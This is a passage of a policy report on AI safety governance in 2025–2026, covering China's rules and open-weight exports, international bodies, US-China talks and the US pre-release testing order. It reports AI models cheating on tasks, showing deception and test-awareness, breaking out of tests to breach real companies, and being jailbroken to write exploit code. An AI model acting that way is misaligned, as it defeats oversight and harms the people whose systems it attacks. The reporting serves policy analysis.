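Such indexes may underrate Chinese companies because they reward publication, while Chinese developers give their safety assessments to the regulator in private. But the legally required assessments are mostly about content, so there is little reason to think that they contain thorough work on biological weapons or loss of control.

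Outside tests have also found weak safeguards in DeepSeek's models. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model had complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals. The American models tested for comparison complied with 8 percent. CAISI has a mandate to compare American systems with those of adversaries, so its findings may need independent confirmation. UK AISI provided some support in 2026, when it found that users could get past DeepSeek's safeguards on cybersecurity by asking again, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven.

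A major Chinese state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and concluded that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Before the breaches of summer 2026, the think tank also acknowledged the danger of losing control of very advanced AI, but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it judged this unlikely in the near term. CAICT, a state research academy, runs another testing programme that invites companies to register for safety evaluations, according to Ding's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so a company with a weak model can presumably choose not to take part.

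Some Chinese developers appeared to change their safety practices in 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that ByteDance had set up a safety department, that the Kimi models had new limits on offensive cyber use, and that DeepSeek was trying to stop its agents from cheating on their tasks. The newsletter also reported that Concordia's own risk monitoring in May showed safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold, as several models crossed a key threshold. These results suggest the new safety work has not kept up with the models' abilities.

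### Open weights and the October export controls

China probably affects AI safety in other countries most through the open-weight models its companies release. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the company called the largest open-weight system yet built. Evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026).

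Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* explains why open models suit China. They win goodwill and customers abroad, attract investors and talent to young companies, and undercut expensive American rivals. They also help companies that have too few chips to serve many users themselves. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond DeepSeek* that wide adoption of the models may reshape AI governance and safety beyond China.

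In China's own framework, TC260 recognises that people can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that its developer can't repair every copy. The 2023 rules do little about this, because they cover services for the public in mainland China, not weights that someone in another country downloads. TC260 also criticises closed models because outsiders struggle to inspect their safety rules. Easier inspection is an advantage of open models, and UK AISI has used it to test Chinese models without asking permission, but inspection doesn't undo the release of a model that turns out to be dangerous.

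On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed rules that could give the state more control over AI exports. The draft adds 23 AI technologies to China's export control list. It would ban the export of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data and from agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

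The proposed controls would leave most access unchanged, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Six days after the proposal, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Z.ai, which released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, had put the weights online by then.

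The registration could become a safety check on open-weight models, something neither California nor New York requires. For now it looks more like a way to keep sensitive technology in China. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may later treat open models differently according to their risk. Such a system would address the safety risks more directly if officials measured dangerous capabilities as well as strategic value.

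### How far China advanced

The results of the five checks are mixed. China's written mandate on frontier risk has grown each year, and officials review public services before launch. But no binding rule requires companies to test for catastrophic capabilities, and the rules exempt internal use, where several of the worst incidents of 2026 began. The regulator publishes lists of registered services but not its test results, so outsiders can't judge the quality of the testing.

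The comparison also depends on the date. By the summer of 2025, Washington had repealed Biden's reporting duty and Europe was under pressure to delay its AI Act, while China was preparing its second framework. By December 2026, large developers had legally binding duties concerning catastrophic risk in California and the European Union. China still had no equivalent, although unlike the West it had moved steadily in one direction.

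Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China offers one explanation for this steadiness, writing in the *Trivium China Weekly Recap* that Beijing sees AI as a decade-long contest. That view makes tighter rules and a willingness to slow some releases easier to understand, since a government that thinks it has time can tolerate registration delays. But Beijing has shown no interest in slowing the technology itself. When American AI leaders proposed a slower pace in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

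### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China argued abroad for global AI rules more consistently than the United States did. On 26 July 2025, three days after Trump's AI Action Plan, it presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan called for risk assessments, common testing methods, sharing information about threats and help for developing countries. Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation at the same event. Concordia AI found the safety proposals detailed but their implementation unclear.

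The organisation had been a proposal for a year when China and 28 other countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The organisation has its seat in Shanghai.

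The organisation's stated aims are to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called it an answer to the Global South, and the Jamestown Foundation describes its purpose as closing an "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries. These aims are reasonable, and Western summits had often neglected them. But on frontier safety, the organisation is so far mostly a forum for discussion. Its published aims do not include testing models or inspecting developers, and the United States, home to the most capable models, is not a founding member.

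### The talks with the United States

The United States and China, which build nearly all frontier models, began discussing them again in 2026. Their officials had held one formal dialogue under President Biden, in May 2024. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says safety returned to the agenda because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments in spring 2026.

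During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had begun work on a protocol for safety practices, meant to keep the strongest models away from non-state actors. He thought China was willing to talk because America was ahead, according to clawdbytes's (2026) account of his CNBC interview. Both governments have an interest in this, since a terrorist group with a powerful model could threaten both.

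Chinese and US officials held a first round of AI talks in September, alongside trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' versions of the announcement. The promises are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

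If a model escaped its developer's control and spread across borders, a quick warning through the incident channel might help the other country protect its networks and keep it from mistaking the attack for a deliberate one. But by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without a threshold for reporting, either government can decide that an incident that embarrasses it doesn't need to be reported.

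Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails, but that the United States had tightened chip export restrictions just before the meeting. The same day, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The leaders also discussed superintelligence, without discussing what the word meant.

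## International bodies that survived or grew

Most international work on AI safety took place outside the talks between the United States and China. Five projects kept going through the retreats of 2025, though none of them can stop a company from releasing a model. They are a scientific report, a network of government testing institutes, a UN panel with a yearly conference, a human rights treaty, and a scheme in which developers report on their own practices.

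| Body | Began | Who runs it | Power over developers | American position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | First edition January 2025 | Independent experts, with a secretariat in UK AISI | None | Backed the first edition but not the second |
| Network of safety institutes | November 2024 | Its members, with Britain as coordinator | None | Founding member, still a member in December 2025 |
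| UN panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | 40 experts for the panel, two diplomats for the Dialogue | None | Let the founding resolution pass, then voted against the panel |
| Council of Europe convention | May 2024 | Governments that ratify it | Only through national measures | Signed in September 2024 |
| OECD reporting scheme | February 2025 | The OECD, at the G7's request | None | Helped to create it through the G7 |

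### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio chairs the scientific review of advanced AI that the governments at Bletchley requested. Britain commissioned the review and UK AISI hosts its secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. For the second edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, and more than 100 experts contributed. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the experts had full discretion over the content.

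The advisers give only technical feedback, according to *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025). A government therefore can't strike out a finding it dislikes, the way it might at a summit. It also doesn't have to defend any policy, because the report endorses none.

The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025. Two interim updates followed that year because an annual report was too slow for the subject, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management. It found that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, but that nobody could be sure how well the frameworks worked, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

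The second full edition followed in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. It concluded that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially and that risk management was improving but still insufficient. Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Some frontier models had since shown early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, which includes recognising when someone is testing them.

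The United States backed the first edition of the International AI Safety Report but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed. The advisory panel shrank from 30 countries in November to 29, which would be consistent with an American departure. The second edition still came out on time, because Britain had commissioned it and the experts did not need US approval. It probably lost some influence in the United States, where it would be most useful.

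### The network of safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which grew out of the Seoul summit, launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members were the institutes or offices of Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) described them as technical organisations that would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them.

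A year later, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*, 2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. The United States was still a member, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). The new name may have made it easier for CAISI to stay, though this is not the official explanation.

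When the network changed its name, it also narrowed its purpose. It now concentrates on the science of testing, whereas its founders had also wanted it to suggest solutions to the risks. Its members have since set out where they agree and disagree about evaluation methods, as described in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They later met in Seoul and published a document on best practice, according to the institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

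This work is useful because two institutes testing the same model for hacking ability may reach opposite conclusions if one gives it better tools and ten times as many attempts. The developer can then quote whichever result it prefers. Agreed methods would make that harder. They would also be needed to measure models against shared risk thresholds of the kind ministers promised in Seoul. But the network cannot make a developer hand over a model, and a best-practice document does not settle how much risk is too much.

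### The UN panel and the Geneva Dialogue

The UN's two bodies have the broadest membership. Governments agreed to create them in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly set their terms in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly conference of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

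Both bodies have narrow mandates and little money. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) excludes military AI and requires the panel's annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Support comes from existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, which must be made public.

The American position hardened over six months. The General Assembly adopted the AI resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States let it through, although it was clearly willing to object alone. At the same meeting, it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

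On 12 February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote on the members of the UN's artificial intelligence panel and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to a Russian nominee who it said helped run a state-owned bank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted with Russia and China, the Inquirer reported.

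The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, after three months' work. The panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. It also warns that governments need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) adds two of the details: the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, and the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months.

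Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and they made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so agreement between the two reports is not fully independent confirmation of their findings. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, on 23 September, he told the Council's members that they faced an unprecedented threat and had to act. He may well be right, but a government that dislikes the panel's findings can cite the speech as evidence that its co-chair is an advocate. In February, Britain had asked the panel to publish its rules for using evidence and handling disagreements, and doing so would be a good defence against this charge.

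Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. More than 60 ministers came, as CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* noted, but the United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The organisers had collected over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. This helps explain why a forum open to every country drifts away from frontier risk, since a government with no frontier developer has more to gain from access to AI than from rules for companies it can't regulate.

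The meeting produced no agreement between governments, only an 18-page summary by its two co-chairs, published on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI holds promise for development but carries wide-ranging risks.
- Countries differ greatly in computing power, data and skills, and closing the gap will take investment.
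- Governments must protect human rights, and children in particular.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Countries did not fully agree even on the third point. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared their statements and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights. Access to the technology was the only recurring theme that might lead to commitments. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including everyone makes the process legitimate but weakens what it can agree on, a problem critics had also seen in Paris.

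Some participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised were more positive. They thought that Geneva had given governments in the Global South their first real chance to shape AI governance, and that the panel's report had led the UN to address safety as well as capacity-building.

In September, twenty countries and the EU asked the UN for a watchdog that could verify compliance with AI rules (Linford, 2026, *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier*). The United States and China were not among them. White House adviser Michael Kratsios then rejected global AI rules at the Security Council, as he had in New Delhi, though the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for them (Linford, 2026, *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists*). China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish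 Times, 2026).

The Trump administration makes international agreements on AI when they suit its aims. In June, 34 countries joined it in a statement on AI opportunity at a Washington summit on technology supply chains. A State Department official told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

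### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. It adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024, after negotiations that included the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. The convention requires governments to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is the only one of the five projects that creates legal duties, though it was not designed for loss of control or engineered pathogens.

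The EU, Britain, Israel and the United States were among those that signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, according to Irish Tech News. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, the day Vice President Vance attacked AI regulation in a speech in Paris. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

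Signing a treaty shows support for it, but a country is not bound until it ratifies. The EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and takes effect a little over three months after the fifth, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards the three. At the end of June, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still showed no date of entry into force for the EU.

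The convention has steadily gained signatures but has been slow to gain legal force. Its effect on companies may vary by country, because each government has some choice over how to deal with private developers. The convention probably adds little in the EU, which already has the AI Act, but it could matter more in countries that ratify it without having an AI law of their own.

### The OECD's reporting scheme

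The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, collects and publishes AI developers' reports on how they manage risk. The scheme grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency and which produced a voluntary code of conduct. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives the scheme's launch date as 7 February 2025. Organisations answer questions in seven areas, such as how they identify risks and who is responsible for them.

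The first 19 reports appeared in April 2025, and the OECD hailed them in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. By late 2025 there were 24, according to the Observatorio Global UDLAP, a research group at a Mexican university. That growth is slow, but the scheme did not shrink as the US government turned against regulation.

In spring 2026, the OECD revised the scheme's questions and asked organisations to use the new version by 1 September if they wanted to be in its next review (OECD, 2026). G7 leaders did not mention the scheme in their texts that June, as Tanner and colleagues point out, so it has survived without much political attention.

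Participation is voluntary, and the OECD warns that it does not count as compliance with any other rules. Companies write the answers themselves, and publication does not prove that the answers are true. The scheme's main advantage is that different companies answer the same questions, so readers can see what each one leaves out, which is harder to notice in a safety framework that a company designs alone.

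### Why they lasted

All five projects are cheap compared with building or regulating frontier AI. The UN bodies rely on existing resources, and the OECD and the network use organisations that already have staff. Closing them would save a government little money and win a politician little credit. This fits the argument in *Dismantling public policy* that politicians cut openly when they expect to benefit.

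Weak powers also helped these bodies survive. A developer has no reason to hire lobbyists against a report it can ignore. The one binding instrument, the Council of Europe's convention, has been the slowest to take effect. But weak powers don't fully explain their survival, because the thresholds promised in Seoul would not have bound anyone either, and they still disappeared. Unlike those thresholds, the scientific report has a chair, a secretariat and a next edition to prepare.

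Having several sponsors protected the projects from a change of government in any one country. The United States could withdraw its backing from the report and vote against the panel without ending either. But this protection is limited because UK AISI houses the report's secretariat and Britain coordinates the network, so a British government that lost interest could damage both.

It also mattered that scientists wrote the two scientific reports. Ministers at a summit have to agree on every sentence of a declaration, and a new government can insist on deletions, which may be what happened in Paris. The reports don't require such agreement, so they could keep covering loss of control while the leaders' declarations stopped mentioning it.

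### Did their work change any decisions?

A sceptic can reply that these bodies survived because they constrain no one. The best way to test this is to look for decisions that would have been different without them. There are a few candidates, all involving the International AI Safety Report:

- **California:** SB 53's rules on incident reporting draw partly on the report, according to Tanner and colleagues. This is the strongest case, because the result has legal force, though the state's own expert group probably had more influence. The rules also failed to cover the breach at Hugging Face.
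- **Britain:** Peter Kyle cited the report in 2025 to defend UK AISI's work on loss of control. He might have kept that work anyway, but a minister who wants to protect unfashionable research needs something to cite.
- **China:** participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised said that Chinese AI law uses the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. Their remarks were anonymous, so they are hard to check.

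The OECD's scheme may have changed some companies' internal practices. *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists several internal benefits that participants described. But the companies were praising a voluntary exercise to one of its sponsors, and writing a report can benefit a company without making its models safer.

There is no clear case of a developer delaying a model, or a government restricting one, because of any of the five bodies. OpenAI paused its training after its own models broke out of their tests, and it did not need a UN finding to do so. The sceptic is therefore right about direct constraint. But the California case suggests that a body with no powers can still supply definitions and evidence to people with power. This influence is modest and depends on a legislature being willing to act.

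The proposed UN watchdog would be a harder test of whether these bodies can grow, because its inspectors would need access to American and Chinese developers. A General Assembly vote, even by a large majority, can't secure that access. For now, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have the smaller task of getting governments to agree on priorities. The Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The General Assembly can then decide, in the session that opens that September, whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

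## Washington returns to testing models before release, April to August 2026

The United States rejected global rules on AI throughout 2026, but its government became much more interested in what new models could do. In June President Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit models for review before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to take two models off the market. By August officials had finished a testing framework but declined to publish it.

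### What changed minds

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April, did the most to change the debate. Officials who disliked talk of "AI safety" could take the danger of its hacking skill seriously. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the White House had been scrambling to understand what the model could do since Anthropic announced it.

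At the end of April the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings with technology companies and trade groups. It was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI systems before federal, state and local governments used them. One source told Axios that the plan predated Mythos, so the model may have sped up a change already under way. Economic advisers still worried that new rules would complicate the release of models, while security officials worried about a major cyberattack.

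Officials also wanted to use Mythos. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but by May the White House was looking for a way around the ban.

In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed three break-ins by its own models during tests. These disclosures came after the June order and so don't explain it, but they made the unfinished framework more urgent. They also showed that models could attack real companies without anyone intending it, whereas Mythos had frightened officials because criminals or foreign spies might use such a model.

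### The draft that Trump did not sign

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May with the heads of leading AI companies present. The draft would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before other outsiders received them. Trump postponed the signing a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that America was leading China and "I didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead", according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

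Since the previous evening, Trump had spoken with Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March. Semafor reported that the campaign succeeded because it appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office who wanted faster AI development. The industry was divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated they favoured the voluntary reviews, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).

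*Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order* (Cai, 2026) reports, citing a White House official, that Sacks feared voluntary reviews would one day become mandatory. The draft explicitly ruled out licensing, but a later president could write a different order, and companies would by then be used to the reviews. Supporters of oversight hoped for much the same outcome, which suggests that Sacks had judged the politics correctly.

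A more practical objection was that, in so close a race, a 90-day review could erase most of the leading company's advantage. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR. Others asked whether the arrangement would stop a developer from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests, as UK AISI does. One industry source also wondered why the Treasury had a leading role in finding and fixing security flaws when other agencies had more experience.

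Critics of the draft paid less attention to what it left out. The day before the planned ceremony, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the order would put off deciding what to do if a review found a model dangerous.

### The order of 2 June

Trump signed the order privately twelve days later. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, pointed out that the text was nearly identical to the draft. BGR found two notable differences. The maximum review fell from 90 days to 30, and the order formally added the commerce secretary to the officials to consult. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

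The order, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. **Benchmarks.** The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. They also set the level of ability at which a model needs special treatment.
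2. **Designation.** A developer can ask whether a model it is building reaches that level. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether it is a "covered frontier model".
3. **Government access.** The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets.
4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government choose outside organisations to receive the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

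The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public release. If a developer planned to give its partners a model on 1 October, the government could have it from the beginning of September, and everyone else would get it later. The order sets no length for the partners' head start. In effect, the order turns Anthropic's approach to releasing Mythos Preview into a general procedure and adds a government review at the start.

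Every step requires the developer's consent. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, and it sets no penalty for declining to take part. It also leaves open the question Mitchell had raised about dangerous models. The administration had to answer that question within two weeks, and it used a different law to do so.

### How the Commerce Department stopped two models

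At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, the Commerce Department directed the company to bar all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban included those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

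Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, had prompted the directive by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other companies' models had similar weaknesses. If so, the government had imposed a very broad ban in response to a fairly ordinary jailbreak.

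Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence for certain transactions. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic rested on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

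Both powers exist, but using them this way was new. Even Biden's AI Diffusion Rule had controlled only model weights, whereas Lutnick's letter seemed to cover the model itself. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had told cloud companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which implies that many legislators thought it had none. The department also used a rule about a few hostile intelligence services to exclude all foreigners. Mayer Brown accepted that the fear of foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, but found no precedent for a ban this wide.

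An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the government's powers. The department lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, so the courts had little time to consider that argument.

Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Defense Department in court. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that nobody had explained why only Anthropic's models received this treatment. Some evidence against the suspicion came on 26 June, when OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the government had approved. The two cases are not quite equal, though, because Anthropic was ordered rather than asked.

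The government restored access in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the ban on Mythos 5, and Anthropic began supplying the model to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a filter that detects misuse, which blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases. CAISI reviewed the new safeguards, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that Fable 5 was available to everyone again, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

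Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, Trump's order had declined to require approval before release. The two did not formally conflict, because the order also left agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. Still, any developer could now see that a voluntary review might be the easier option.

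Other companies did cooperate. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 more widely on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Pre-release review had become fairly normal before the rules for it were finished.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had met the order's deadline for the framework, but it would not disclose the contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia.

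The order explicitly classifies the benchmarking process, and officials also keep the threshold for covered models secret. The framework is unclassified, but the order does not require its publication, and an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework was supposed to set out how the government would protect models in its care and who could become a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify.

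The framework would exempt lower-cost open models, according to a leaked detail reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption may matter little at first if these models are too weak at hacking to reach the threshold. But the best open models were only months behind closed ones in UK AISI's tests, and nobody can recall an open model after its release.

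There is a reasonable argument for keeping the benchmarks secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, and a hostile government could learn which attacks American officials feared most. That argument applies much less clearly to confidentiality terms or the rules for choosing partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

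Londoño (2026) sets out the objection at more length in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. An outside evaluation is meant to have somebody other than the developer vouch for the model. If outsiders don't know who ran the tests, what they tested or what they found, they have to trust the government as well as the company. Some will suspect that officials were lenient with a favoured company, and others that they held back an unpopular one for political reasons. Londoño also asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage if officials had approved the model.

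Secrecy also favours the companies that were shown the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers had largely missed the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. In Paris, Vance had warned about safety rules that serve big companies. His warning fits a framework that only selected companies can read better than it fitted the Seoul thresholds.

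*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that federal agencies also faced a lawsuit over the framework by early September. The White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September.

### The new system and the old duties

Axios observed that many of the ideas the White House considered in the spring were already in Biden's order. The resulting systems, however, are quite different.

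| | Biden's reporting duty | Trump's system, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Models covered | Above a published computing threshold | Above a classified threshold of hacking ability |
| What developers provide | Training plans, security measures and test results | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
| Legal force | Mandatory | Voluntary, but Commerce has used export controls |
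| Lead agency | Commerce Department | NSA, for deciding which models are covered |
| Openness | Public rules, confidential answers | Classified benchmarks, unpublished framework |

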